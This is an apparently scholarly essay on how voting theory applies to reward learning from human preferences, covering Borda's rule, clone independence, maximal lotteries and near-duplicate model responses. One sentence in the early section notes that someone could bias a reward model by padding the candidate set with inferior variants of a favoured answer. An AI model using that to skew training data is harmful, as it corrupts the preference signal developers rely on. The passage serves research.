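The reversal happens because everyone prefers red to green, so adding green gives red five more points and blue only three. If people were indifferent between red and green, as they would be between two copies of the same text, each of the two colours would get half a point per person from that comparison. Red would then gain 2.5 points and blue 3, so blue would stay ahead. In the example with a, b and c, by contrast, the duplicate tied with its original, and the reversal came from the extra weight on c.

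Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2022), in *Obvious Independence of Clones*, call Borda's rule "clone-positive" because having clones helps a candidate win. For text, it would be more accurate to say that having *worse* clones helps. When 60% of people prefer blue to red and 60% prefer blue to green, red overtakes blue only if more than 80% prefer red to green. If red has three inferior variants instead of one, just over two thirds is enough. Someone who wants the reward model to favour a particular answer could therefore add several clumsy versions of it to the candidate set. Procaccia and colleagues list both adversarial manipulation and accidental repetition as causes of unbalanced data.

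### Earlier warnings, and two meanings of independence

Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe the switch to red as a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In Kenneth Arrow's sense, IIA means that the collective choice between two alternatives depends only on how people rank those two. In *RLHF and IIA* (2023), Xu and colleagues had earlier objected to reward learning because its models *assume* IIA. The two complaints are compatible because Xu and colleagues were using the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's definition. Luce's condition concerns the choices people make, and requires the ratio between the shares choosing two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer.

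The "dog", "cat" and "feline" example comes from their paper. Suppose half of a population prefers "dog" and half "cat", and then "feline" becomes available. People who like dogs should still choose "dog", so its share should stay at a half while the other two words divide the rest. A model with Luce's property must keep "dog" and "cat" equal. If it also treats "cat" and "feline" alike, it predicts a third for each word, so "dog" loses support to a synonym for "cat". Near-duplicates therefore cause trouble both in the collective ranking that reward learning produces, which violates Arrow's condition, and in its model of individual choice, which assumes Luce's.

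Xu and colleagues mostly studied queries that show annotators more than two responses. They found that a seemingly harmless change from two responses per query to four could make a standard pipeline fail badly, and that the same assumption makes two other training methods misbehave on standard preference data. As Procaccia and colleagues note, these results rely on a simple model with two types of message and two types of person, each of whom likes one type of message and gets nothing from the other. The results therefore don't show what happens when preferences are more varied.

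In the position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer and colleagues explicitly connected the problem to clones. In their example, a group is choosing a restaurant, and someone argues that the two floors of the Chinese restaurant should count as separate options. Restaurants are seldom clones unless someone splits one like this, but a chatbot's answers to the same question can easily be. They warned that reward learning "badly violates independence of clones" because it implicitly uses Borda's rule.

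### Robustness to approximate clones

Procaccia and colleagues turned the warning into a formal requirement. They represent each response as a point in space, such as its embedding, a vector of numbers computed from the text. They assume that annotators' values vary smoothly, so nearby responses are worth nearly the same to every annotator. The requirement applies only to datasets whose observed win rates equal the true ones, since otherwise another near-copy could supply useful data.

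A reward-learning method is robust to approximate clones if, for any candidate set and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 with the following property. Adding a new response within ε of an existing one

- gives the two responses rewards within δ of each other, and
- changes the reward of every response already in the set by at most δ.

This is stricter in one respect than Tideman's criterion, which concerns who wins. Here, all the rewards have to stay nearly the same. That is reasonable because training uses the rewards of all the responses a model might produce, including those that would never come first.

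The standard Bradley–Terry fit with a penalty on large rewards fails the requirement. In the proof, 40% of annotators rank three responses in the order a, b, c, 30% rank them c, a, b, and 30% rank them b, c, a, with some random noise in each comparison. The win rates are 0.64 for a over b, 0.64 for b over c and 0.55 for c over a. If each response's comparison with itself counts as a half, the win rates sum to 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. Adding an exact copy of c changes the sums to 2.04 for a, 2.14 for b and 1.91 for each copy of c, so b replaces a at the top.

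The fitted rewards have the same order as the Borda scores, so a's reward is higher than b's before the copy is added and lower afterwards. At least one of the two rewards must therefore change by some fixed amount. The copy is at distance zero from c, so it is within ε of c for every positive ε. If δ is smaller than that fixed amount, no ε can work.

The maximal lottery for the same population gives a and c probabilities of about 0.42 each and b 0.15. Copying c leaves the probabilities of a and b unchanged, and the copies share c's probability. Borda's rule therefore promotes b after the duplication, although b has the lowest probability in the lottery.

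A developer can repair this example by merging exact copies before fitting, but that doesn't make the method robust. A paraphrase that changes one adjective wouldn't be merged, yet it adds almost the same win rates to every average as an exact copy would. Its contribution doesn't shrink as it gets closer to the original. Merging all responses within some fixed distance doesn't solve the problem either, because a response just outside that distance still counts in full.

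### The "Describe Paris" case study

Procaccia and colleagues tested whether the effect persists in a reward model that shares parameters across responses, using a small experiment with one prompt, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotators, who differed in how much they wanted to read about food, art or romance. One dataset contained the original descriptions, and another also included approximate clones.

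The researchers converted the descriptions into embeddings and trained a neural network on each dataset to predict the annotators' choices. They then compared the average reward for descriptions on each topic. Romance had the highest average without the added clones, but art had the highest once they were included. Both datasets were fairly large, and the researchers argue that chance in generating the data or training the network can't explain the change. Adding the clones hardly changed the averages when the researchers used a weighted version of the fit, which they propose as a remedy.

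The case study is useful evidence because the theorem doesn't cover it directly. The theorem assumes many comparisons of every pair, while each response in the case study appeared in only one comparison. A network could in principle have learned to give similar descriptions similar rewards, regardless of how many there were. This one evidently learned the similarity, but the number of similar descriptions still affected its rewards. That makes sense because sharing parameters lets the network pool comparisons from similar responses but doesn't make it give each topic equal weight.

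The study doesn't establish how common such reversals are. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that they built the example to show a failure, and that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" would probably mix the topics instead of falling into three groups. The effect also depends on what the annotators prefer. If they had all preferred romance, extra descriptions of art wouldn't have put art on top. A language model told to care about food may be more consistent than a person who likes food, so the sharp disagreement in the data could be partly an artefact of the simulation. Repeating the study with human annotators and responses a model actually produces would be much more informative.

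### Does the spread of opponents carry information?

One serious defence of Borda's rule is that its sensitivity to other alternatives is useful. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that Arrow's condition is too strict because it prevents a rule from accounting for how strongly people feel. If one voter ranks x just above y and another ranks y far above x, with many alternatives in between, the second voter plausibly cares more. Maskin's weaker condition lets the collective ranking of x and y depend on how many alternatives each person places between them. Only Borda's rule satisfies both this condition and a set of other axioms that nearly all familiar voting rules meet. Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finitely many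 voters by requiring that the rule not overreact to small changes in their preferences.

A formula in *Distributional Preference Learning* shows when strength of feeling can be inferred from rank. If the comparisons contain no random noise, an annotator prefers a response to a random opponent exactly when the opponent has lower utility for them. The response's win rate for that annotator is therefore the share of opponents with lower utility. The Borda score averages these shares over annotators. If the opponents' utilities are spread evenly over the same range for every annotator, the share rises linearly with utility, and Borda's rule ranks responses by average utility.

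This doesn't hold for other spreads. If the opponents bunch around the middle, as in a normal distribution, the share changes quickly near the centre and hardly at all at the extremes, so strong feelings count for too little. In the paper's example, the learned reward gave too little weight to a minority of low-income students who cared a great deal about information on Pell Grants. So even without clones, the score measures what Maskin wants only if the opponents are suitably spread.

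Near-duplicates can widen the gap between two responses in a person's ranking without changing how strongly that person prefers one to the other. Suppose Ana ranks x above y with nine other responses between them, while Ben ranks y immediately above x. Borda's rule favours x, perhaps rightly. The model then writes a new response w, which Ana ranks last and Ben ranks between y and x. With one copy of w, x still wins, because Ana has nine responses between x and y and Ben has one. With ten copies, Ben has ten and y wins. Ben's attitude to x and y is the same after the tenth copy as after the first, so the gap in his ranking doesn't measure how strongly he prefers y.

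Repetition may be a sign that the river is a good metaphor, as a supporter of Borda's rule could argue. Halpern and colleagues allow for this when they say that the number of variants reflects the sampling and filtering process "as much as" human preference. But that would be evidence about the river's appeal. Borda's rule uses the number of river responses to decide how much the comparison between thief and river should count when the thief competes with the loan, and it is hard to see why popularity in the training text should determine that weight.

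Borda's rule also may not serve average utility better than a maximal lottery does. Halpern and colleagues report results by Gölz and colleagues on distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a rule delivers. The bounds depend on η, which measures how sharply annotators' choices respond to differences in utility. For large η, the distortion of Borda's rule is at least about η, while that of a maximal lottery is at most about η/2. When each annotator contributes a single comparison, no rule can guarantee distortion much below η/2. These bounds describe the worst case over both annotators' preferences and how the developer samples pairs, so they don't show that a maximal lottery does better on a typical prompt.

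Maskin's argument is stronger when someone has chosen the alternatives carefully, so that the number ranked between x and y means roughly the same thing for every voter. A developer could try to do this for a prompt by comparing each response with a fixed panel of distinct answers. Borda scores would then depend on opponents the developer chose deliberately, and adding a sixth river response would not change any other response's score.

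## When two model responses count as clones

A developer who wants a panel of distinct answers has to decide which answers are clones. Clonehood depends on people's preferences, so software that compares only the text can't reliably identify clones, even though it avoids the need to ask anyone's opinion. Two texts can be very close without being clones, and how often this happens depends on how strongly annotators react to length, tone and layout. Several recent studies suggest that they can react strongly.

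### Five tests

| Test | Two responses pass if | What else follows |
|---|---|---|
| Same string | they match character for character | all four tests below |
| Same meaning | each entails the other, given the prompt | nothing |
| Small embedding distance | the vectors that represent them are closer than some threshold | nothing |
| Adjacency | no annotator ranks a third response between them | equal margins |
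| Equal margins | they have the same margin against every other response | nothing |

Exact copies pass every test as long as annotators judge only the text. The proof of composition consistency showed that adjacency implies equal margins, and there are no other implications among the tests. A maximal lottery requires only equal margins, so the other tests are useful only as evidence about margins.

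The meaning test comes from *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which measures how unsure a language model is about its answer. If a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, it is less unsure than it would be if all three answers disagreed. The paper's measure, semantic entropy, adds up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning before calculating how spread out the distribution is. Two answers have the same meaning if each entails the other in the context of the question. The context is needed because "Paris" alone isn't a statement and entails nothing, but as a reply to the question it entails "It's Paris".

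A classifier checks entailment in both directions. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand, the classifier's accuracy was 92.7% on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. These were mostly short factual answers, and longer responses are harder to classify. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes two accurate accounts of heating ice that fail the entailment test because they present the information in a different order. An extra correct detail can also make a pair fail, since the shorter response doesn't entail the longer one. Embedding similarity scores stay high under both kinds of variation, but they are also high for responses with different ideas.

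Neither entailment nor embedding methods fully reproduce a person's judgment of which answers mean the same thing. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings of answers with a human annotator's. Two entailment methods and one embedding method scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on measures of agreement where 1 is perfect.

Adjacency is very hard to satisfy when there are many annotators, because a single unusual ranking can violate it. *Independence of Approximate Clones* makes the same point about large elections, where perfect clones are unlikely. Equal margins are a little easier to achieve, since unusual rankings in opposite directions can cancel out.

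Two responses can also each form a clone pair with a third without forming one with each other. By contrast, if A means the same as B and B the same as C, then A means the same as C, which lets Kuhn and colleagues compare each new answer with just one member of each existing group. In the earlier example of short, medium and long responses, the medium one forms a clone pair with each of the others, but the short and long ones don't form a pair because every annotator ranks the medium one between them. The three are still clones as a group, so linking pairs that share a response gives a valid group, but not every pair within it is a clone pair.

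### Paraphrases that are not clones, and clones that are not paraphrases

Suppose a traveller asks whether an airline owes a refund for a cancelled flight. One response reads "Yes, you can claim the full fare." A second reads "Yes, obviously you can claim the full fare." The two entail each other and differ by one word. A third gives the same advice politely but at greater length. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer the first response to the third, but only 35 prefer the second to the third, the first two have margins of 0.2 and −0.3 against the third. A maximal lottery over the first and third responses therefore picks the first, but it picks the third if the second response replaces the first.

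Responses with different meanings can also be clones. "Rome" and "London" contradict each other as answers to the question about France, so an entailment classifier does not group them together. Annotators who know the answer rank both below "Paris", which gives each a margin of −1 against it. If "Paris" is the only other candidate, the two wrong answers are clones. Good answers can be clones too. If someone asks for a prime number between 10 and 20, annotators who care only about correctness will treat "13" and "17" alike.

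*A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) suggests that it may be more appropriate to call two answers to a question equivalent if a language model gives them identical scores. This test is closer to the voting-theory idea of clones, and it would group "13" with "17". But a single score can't represent disagreement among annotators. Suppose four of ten annotators rate a response 9 and the other six rate it 4, while all ten rate a second response 6. Both responses average 6, but against a third response that everyone rates 5, the first loses 4 to 6 and the second wins 10 to 0.

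### How much surface changes alter preferences

Most experiments on style compare a response directly with a restyled version of itself. The results are relevant to whether the two versions are clones but don't settle it, because clones can have any margin against each other. A majority of annotators could prefer the version with bullet points even if both versions have the same margin against every other response. That would happen if every annotator saw the bullet points as a small improvement and every rival as much better or much worse. The margins against rivals can't be equal under the Bradley–Terry model, because a response that beats its own paraphrase has a higher reward and therefore a higher win rate against any third response. How much we can learn from a direct comparison therefore depends on how noisy annotators are and how close the rivals are.

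A more informative design compares two versions with the same opponent. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came close to this in a study of legal work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents for 30 tasks at three levels of quality, and practising lawyers compared them in pairs. The better document was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so in a follow-up the researchers kept the better document and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer by about as much as it had been shorter. Twelve of the original lawyers then gave 300 judgments on these revised pairs, having already seen the original versions.

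The better document won 70.3% of the time against the short version of the weaker document, but 43.7% against the long version. The weaker document's average margin against the same opponents was therefore −0.41 for the short version and 0.13 for the long one. The 95% interval for the change in win rate is wide, from 11 to 41 percentage points. The two versions also weren't strict paraphrases, and Yang and colleagues point out that the longer ones may contain more useful analysis. Still, it would be risky to assume that responses differing in verbosity are near-clones when lawyers are the annotators, even though Halpern and colleagues list changes in verbosity among the "largely surface-level" differences that produce near-duplicates.

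Formatting seems to have smaller effects, at least on average. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. It fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which included model identity and answer presentation, to 127,092 votes with complete measurements. The last column below converts the estimates into a win rate against an otherwise equal answer.

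| One standard deviation more of | Change in the odds of winning | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary variety | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headers | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Lists (not significant) | +1.7% | 50.4% |

These are associations in votes on naturally occurring answers. Good answers may use more bold text, and only an experiment that changed the formatting and kept the content fixed could show whether the formatting itself affects votes. The associations also vary a lot by answer length and task. For length, the increase in odds was 44.6% among shorter answers and 6.3% among longer ones. For bold text, in a model that included only formatting, the increase was 38.9% when users wanted advice and 15.1% for writing tasks. For translation, the association was slightly negative, with an interval that included zero. The differences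 between tasks are only suggestive because a crude keyword rule assigned the task categories.

### Model judges react differently from people

Developers often use language models or reward models as judges, and these have their own sensitivities. The experiment in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) altered only the reference list of each response. Changing the publication years to future or incorrect past dates, or shuffling the words in the titles, lowered four model judges' preference for the response by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. A judge has good reason to penalise a false reference, but software that compared only the main text would rate the altered response as almost identical to the original.

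Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared model judges with people. They had a language model rewrite responses to increase one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Across all features, the models disagreed with that majority 39.4% of the time. Language models used as judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. For list formatting, reward models disagreed with people only about 15% of the time.

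Ordinary paraphrasing can reverse a reward model's preference. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to paraphrase each prompt and both of its responses, then checked whether a reward model still ranked the better response higher. Accuracy fell by 4.9 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on the type of prompt. The ranking must have changed for at least that share of pairs, and for more if some went from wrong to right. On math problems, the good answers in the original benchmark always had one format and the bad ones another. Swapping the formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

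Putting a response in quotation marks preserves its meaning but makes its style worse, so a lower score may be fair. Wu and colleagues therefore changed both responses in a pair and checked whether the ranking changed. The requirement for clones is different because only one response in the pair changes.

These results matter for Nash learning because it trains against a preference model's predicted win rates. If two responses are clones for the human annotators but have different margins in the preference model, the target lottery won't treat them as clones. Two responses can also be clones in the model but not for the annotators, if the model has failed to learn a distinction that people care about.

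### Getting from text distance to margins

Procaccia and colleagues need an assumption to connect embeddings to preferences. For each annotator i with reward function rᵢ, they assume that there is a constant K such that

|rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y)| ≤ K × ‖x − y‖

for any two responses, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between their vectors. Mathematicians call this Lipschitz continuity. It limits how quickly an annotator's reward can change as the text changes, and the same K has to work for every annotator and every pair of responses.

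To see what this implies for margins, take any third response z. In their model, annotator i prefers x to z with probability σ(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(z)). The slope of σ is never more than 1/4, so replacing x with y changes this probability by at most K‖x − y‖/4. The same bound holds for the win rate, which is an average over annotators. A margin is twice the win rate minus one, so

|M(x,z) − M(y,z)| ≤ K × ‖x − y‖ / 2.

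If K is 2, for instance, two responses within a distance of 0.05 have margins within 0.05 of each other against every opponent. Responses close enough in the embedding are therefore near-clones, though they needn't be exact clones unless the distance is zero.

The derivation requires annotators to choose somewhat randomly. Suppose they always choose the response with the higher reward, and they all assign 1.00 to x, 0.99 to z and 0.98 to y. Then x always beats z and y always loses to z, although x and y have almost the same reward. Halpern and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the Lipschitz condition directly to the win rates. This is a stronger assumption about the population because it rules out such a group of annotators.

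The size of K is a bigger worry. A small K is plausible for the typical near-duplicate that Procaccia and colleagues have in mind, a response with one adjective replaced by a synonym. But "take 5 ml" and "take 50 ml" also differ very little as text, and an annotator who knows the medicine will value them very differently. If an embedding places the two close together, K has to be large enough to allow for the difference in value. Because the same K applies to every pair, the bound is then too loose to be of much use for ordinary paraphrases.

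### Similar in what respect?

An embedding gives two texts a single distance, but people can find the same texts alike in one respect and different in another. *C-STS* (Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset of 18,908 similarity judgments, each about a stated aspect of two sentences. One example pairs a sentence about a windsurfer with one about a surfer on a wave. On a scale from 1 to 5, their similarity is 5 for what the person stands on and 1 for what propels the board. Deshpande and colleagues treat an ordinary similarity rating as a weighted average over such aspects, with weights that each judge chooses privately.

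Two responses describing Paris might recommend the same restaurants but different museums. Annotators who read only for the food would rank them next to each other, while those who care about art might put several other responses between them. The two are clones by adjacency only if they match in every aspect that any annotator uses to choose between the candidates. An embedding has one built-in weighting of these aspects, which may not match any annotator's.

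Deshpande and colleagues found that the software they tested adjusted poorly for the aspect. A leading sentence-embedding method had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings on a standard similarity benchmark but only 0.475 on theirs. Flaws in the dataset may explain some of the gap. In *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) re-annotated its validation set and found discrepancies in 55% of cases, which they attributed to labelling errors, badly defined aspects and an unclear task.

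The prompt affects which aspects of a response matter. If it asks for the capital of France, correctness matters most, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" should both beat "London" by nearly the same margin. Wording hardly matters when the rivals are wrong, but if a capable model gives eight correct answers, they differ only in wording. If annotators don't care about wording, the margins between these answers will be near zero, and the answers will remain near-clones. But if some annotators like full sentences, "Paris" and "It's Paris" may have different margins against "The capital of France is Paris". Adding that third answer can then stop the first two from being clones, even though their text hasn't changed.

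Wording is a large part of what annotators judge in a poem. Suppose a user wants a last line for an elegy, and the model offers "His coat still hangs there" and "His coat is still hanging in the same place". The two lines entail each other, but the second loses the rhythm of the first. An annotator could easily rank a line about an empty chair between them. A similarity threshold that works well for factual questions could therefore merge lines that readers of poetry would tell apart.

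### What it would cost to check

Suppose the developer wants to know whether two river metaphors have the same win rate against the thief. One group of n annotators compares the first river with the thief, and another n annotators compare the second. If opinion is roughly evenly divided, each estimated win rate has a standard error of √(0.25/n), and the difference between them has a standard error of √(0.5/n). Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.0125 takes 3,200 comparisons for each river, or 6,400 in total.

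A 95% interval would still extend about 2.5 percentage points either side of the estimated difference, which is roughly the size of the bold-text association in the Compar:IA votes. Halving the interval would take four times as many comparisons. No number of comparisons can prove that the win rates are exactly equal, so the developer also has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

The thief is only one opponent, and with eight responses to a prompt, each response in a pair must be compared with six others. Checking one pair therefore takes 38,400 comparisons. The same comparisons can be used to check several pairs, but checking all 28 pairs still takes 89,600. A single prompt would need nearly two thirds as many comparisons as the 137,113 votes that Zilinskas and colleagues had for their main formatting analysis.

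A paired design needs far fewer comparisons. If each annotator compares both river responses with the thief response, only annotators whose two answers differ add to the uncertainty. When 10% do so, half in each direction, 640 annotators making two comparisons each give the same standard error as the unpaired design. However, annotators who notice the resemblance may repeat their first answer to be consistent, which would hide the difference the developer is looking for.

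Ordinary preference data contain far fewer repeated comparisons than this. Procaccia and colleagues note that developers often generate a new pair of responses each time an annotator is ready, so each response appears in only one comparison. The legal study had 1,530 preference judgments, but more than one lawyer judged the same pair in only three cases.

A developer can query a trained preference model about every pair of responses, using only the compute needed to run it. This would show which responses are clones for the model, which is useful to know before Nash training. It wouldn't show which are clones for people, and the experiments on flattery and paraphrasing suggest that the two can differ considerably. Developers' data on human preferences are far too sparse to reveal clones, so they have to assume that responses with similar text are clones.

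## What happens when the clones are only approximate

Similar text is at most evidence that two responses are near-clones, meaning that their margins against every other response are almost equal. The proof of composition consistency requires exactly equal margins, so it doesn't cover near-clones. Halpern and colleagues warn that adding a near-clone can change a maximal lottery even if the approximation is arbitrarily precise. How much this matters depends on whether the pair's combined probability changes. One response can lose all its probability to its near-clone while their total hardly changes, but the total can also change a lot if their margins against another response are close to zero.

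### Individual responses

The three-cycle formula is enough to derive an example. In the earlier example, a beats b by 0.2, b beats c by 0.4 and c beats a by 0.2, and the lottery is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Suppose the model writes a′, a slightly better wording of a. Out of 200 annotators, 120 prefer a to b and 121 prefer a′ to b, while 80 prefer a to c and 81 prefer a′ to c. 102 prefer a′ to a. The new margins are M(a′,b) = 0.21, M(a′,c) = −0.19 and M(a′,a) = 0.02.

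Response a′ now does better than a against every opponent. If a maximal lottery put positive probability on a, moving that probability to a′ would produce a lottery with a positive expected margin against every lottery, including itself. That is impossible, because a lottery's expected margin against itself is zero. So a gets zero probability, and a′, b and c form a cycle with probabilities in the ratio 0.40 : 0.19 : 0.21.

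| Candidate set | a | a′ | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a′ | 0.50 | – | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| a′ slightly better than a everywhere | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2375 | 0.2625 |
| a′ slightly worse than a everywhere | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| a′ loses to a but does better against b and c | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

One annotator's vote against b, another's against c and a 102 to 98 split between the two wordings are enough to reduce a's probability from 0.50 to zero. The two wordings together still get exactly half the probability, and the probabilities of b and c each change by little more than a percentage point.

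If a′ is an inferior wording of a, meaning that it does no better than a against any opponent, adding it leaves the probabilities of b and c unchanged, because replacing a′ with a never hurts a lottery. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, prove a similar result for a variant of maximal lotteries that guards against shifts in the annotator population.

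The last row of the table could not occur with exact clones. In that row, M(a′,b) = 0.24, M(a′,c) = −0.16 and M(a′,a) = −0.02, so a majority prefers a to a′. If the two were exact clones, a would get their whole share. Instead a′ gets it, because its gains of 0.04 against b and c outweigh its loss of 0.02 to a. If all three differences shrink in proportion, a′ still gets the whole share, however small they become. So the rule for dividing probability within a group, which composition consistency guarantees for exact clones, can fail for arbitrarily close ones. For a developer, finding all of an idea's probability on one paraphrase doesn't show that annotators prefer it to the others.

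### Why the group's total is usually stable

The total stayed at 0.50 in every row, and the probabilities of b and c changed only a little. They can't change much, for a general reason. Suppose the margins of a series of newcomers against b and c get closer and closer to those of a, and we choose a maximal lottery for each newcomer. A lottery is maximal when certain sums are at least zero, and such inequalities still hold in the limit. So if the lotteries converge, their limit is a maximal lottery for the limiting margins. This property is called upper hemicontinuity, and Brandl and colleagues use it to show that maximal lotteries satisfy their continuity condition.

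In the limit, the newcomer is an exact clone of a, so cloning consistency requires b and c to have the probabilities they would have without it. If the original lottery is unique, the probabilities of b and c must converge to those values. This holds even if the lotteries themselves don't converge, because every convergent subsequence gives b and c the same limits. So for a fixed set of alternatives with a unique lottery, the combined probability of a and the newcomer is arbitrarily close to a's original probability when the newcomer is close enough to an exact clone. The newcomer's margin against a doesn't have to be small, since exact clones can have any margin against each other.

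The uniqueness requirement is almost always met, and Brandl and colleagues add that a small enough change to the preferences preserves uniqueness.

The argument's weakness is that it provides no measure of how close the clones must be. If we divide the three original margins by ten, so that a beats b by 0.02, b beats c by 0.04 and c beats a by 0.02, the lottery stays the same. If we then add a response a′ that beats a by 0.02 and does 0.01 better than a against b and c, a′ still gets 0.50, but b falls from 0.25 to 0.125 and c rises to 0.375. The new response differs from a by as much as it did in the first example, but its effect on b and c is ten times as large. The effect depends on how large the differences between near-clones are relative to the margins in the rest of the game.

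### Close contests

The total itself can change when the margins against a rival are very small. Suppose a user asks whether to rent or buy a home. Responses x and y both recommend renting, in slightly different words, and z recommends buying. One hundred annotators rank them as follows:

| 28 annotators | 21 annotators | 27 annotators | 22 annotators | 2 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | x | z | z | x |
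| x | y | y | x | z |
| z | z | x | y | y |

Only two people put the advice to buy between the two answers that recommend renting. By most standards x and y are excellent clones. But x beats z by 51 to 49, z beats y by 51 to 49, and y beats x by 55 to 45, which makes a cycle. With M(x,z) = M(z,y) = 0.02 and M(y,x) = d, the three-cycle formula gives

p(x) : p(z) : p(y) = 0.02 : d : 0.02,

so z gets d / (d + 0.04).

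| Candidate set | Probability of the advice to buy |
|---|---|
| x and z | 0 |
| y and z | 1 |
| x, y and z, with d = 0.02 | 0.33 |
| x, y and z, with d = 0.10 (the rankings above) | 0.71 |

If the developer sampled only one wording of "rent", whether the model recommends renting or buying depends on which wording it happened to be. If both are present, the recommendation depends on how strongly annotators prefer one wording to the other, which seems like a bad reason to recommend buying. As is usual in a cycle, z is the safest of the three because y beats x by a fairly large margin, which makes x risky, and y itself loses to z.

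Collecting wordings that are more alike wouldn't rule this out. Multiplying all three margins by one hundredth leaves the lottery unchanged, although x and y are now a hundred times closer. This proves the warning from Halpern and colleagues for group totals as well as for single responses. If instead d stays at 0.10 and only the margins against z shrink, the effect grows. With M(x,z) and M(z,y) both at 0.001, z gets probability 0.98.

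This is consistent with the stability argument. As the margins against z shrink to zero, the contest between x and z approaches an exact tie, where every split between them is a maximal lottery, so the maximal lottery is no longer unique. For any one fixed contest, there is always a degree of closeness that makes near-clones safe, but no single degree works for all contests. Halpern and colleagues' definition of robustness for learned rewards requires the stronger guarantee that one distance works for every candidate set.

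When a Condorcet winner exists, a near-clone is close enough if its margins against the other alternatives differ from the original's by less than the winner's narrowest margin of victory. A near-clone of the winner then also beats all the winner's rivals, so together they keep all the probability. A near-clone of a loser still loses to the winner and gets none. Here x beats z by only 0.02, but the margins of x and y against z differ by 0.04, so the condition fails.

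The trouble comes mainly from the near-tie between x and z, not from the near-clone. Even with x and z alone, the lottery would flip from x to z if two annotators changed their minds. With two alternatives, a maximal lottery follows the majority, so an alternative's probability jumps from 0 to 1 as its support passes one half. Brandl and Brandt describe the idea behind their continuity condition as letting negligibly small groups of voters break ties but nothing more. When renting and buying are almost exactly tied, the choice of wording can decide the result just as such a group can.

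### What the old lottery can lose

Probabilities can jump, but the guarantee that made maximal lotteries attractive degrades gradually. Let p be a maximal lottery over the original alternatives, and let a newcomer a′ resemble one of them, a. Suppose that each alternative's margin against a′ is within e of its margin against a. For a itself this means that the margin between a and a′ is at most e, because a has a margin of zero against itself. Then

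Σₓ p(x) M(x,a′) ≥ Σₓ p(x) M(x,a) − e ≥ −e.

The old lottery loses to the new response by at most e, so its win rate is at least 1/2 − e/2. In the first example, e is 0.02 and the old lottery loses to a′ by 0.015, a win rate of 49.25%. In the housing example, if a developer had settled on x before y appeared, x would lose to y by 0.10, a win rate of 45%.

A lottery with this weaker guarantee is an approximate maximal lottery. This is a natural notion because maximal lotteries are equilibria of a two-player game, as *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) notes. The bound doesn't grow with the number of newcomers. If a model writes a thousand paraphrases and each is within e of some original, the old lottery loses to any one of them, or to any mixture, by at most e. This is probably the most useful fact about near-clones for anyone training a model, because developers can't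 control the number of paraphrases.

Conversely, suppose a developer computes the lottery with a′ included and then replaces a′ with a whenever it is drawn. The resulting lottery loses to any original alternative by at most e times the probability that a′ had. Merging near-duplicates after computing the lottery therefore does little harm by this measure.

The earlier bound on margins, based on text distance, can supply a value for e. In that example, e is 0.05, so the old lottery wins at least 47.5% of the time. If two versions differed as much as the short and long legal documents in the study with practising lawyers, whose average margins were 0.54 apart, the guaranteed win rate would fall to 23%, so the guarantee is only reassuring when the responses are near-clones.

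A change that causes only a small loss in win rate can also matter to many people. In the housing example, 49 annotators rank the advice to buy first and 49 rank it last. Switching the model's advice from renting to buying changes the collective margin very little because the gains and losses nearly cancel, but almost everyone has a favourite and half of them lose it. A margin can be near zero because nobody minds which of two wordings appears, or because the population is split between two opposing pieces of advice. The bound doesn't distinguish between these cases, but developers should probably handle them differently.

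### Approximate clones under other voting rules

Théo Delemazure asks in *Independence of Approximate Clones* whether rules that resist exact clones also resist approximate ones. His theorems cover instant-runoff voting (the single transferable vote with one winner), Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method. Ranked Pairs accepts pairwise victories from the largest to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. The Schulze method compares chains of pairwise victories by the smallest victory in each chain. Delemazure does not study maximal lotteries.

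Delemazure measures how close two candidates are to being clones in two ways. The deletion measure α is the share of voters who don't rank the two next to each other. The swap measure β is the average number of other candidates that voters place between them. Both are zero for exact clones, and they are equal when there are three candidates. With more candidates, they can differ widely. In one of his examples, ten voters rank 100 candidates. Nine voters rank a certain pair together and the tenth ranks one first and the other last, so α is only 0.1 but β is 9.8. For another pair, four voters place one candidate between the two and the rest place none, so both measures are 0.4.

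Under the deletion measure, two candidates' win rates against an outsider differ by at most α, because only voters who place the outsider between them contribute to the difference. Their margins against the outsider therefore differ by at most 2α. In the housing example, α is 0.02 and the margins against z differ by 0.04, the maximum. Neither measure restricts the margin between the two candidates themselves.

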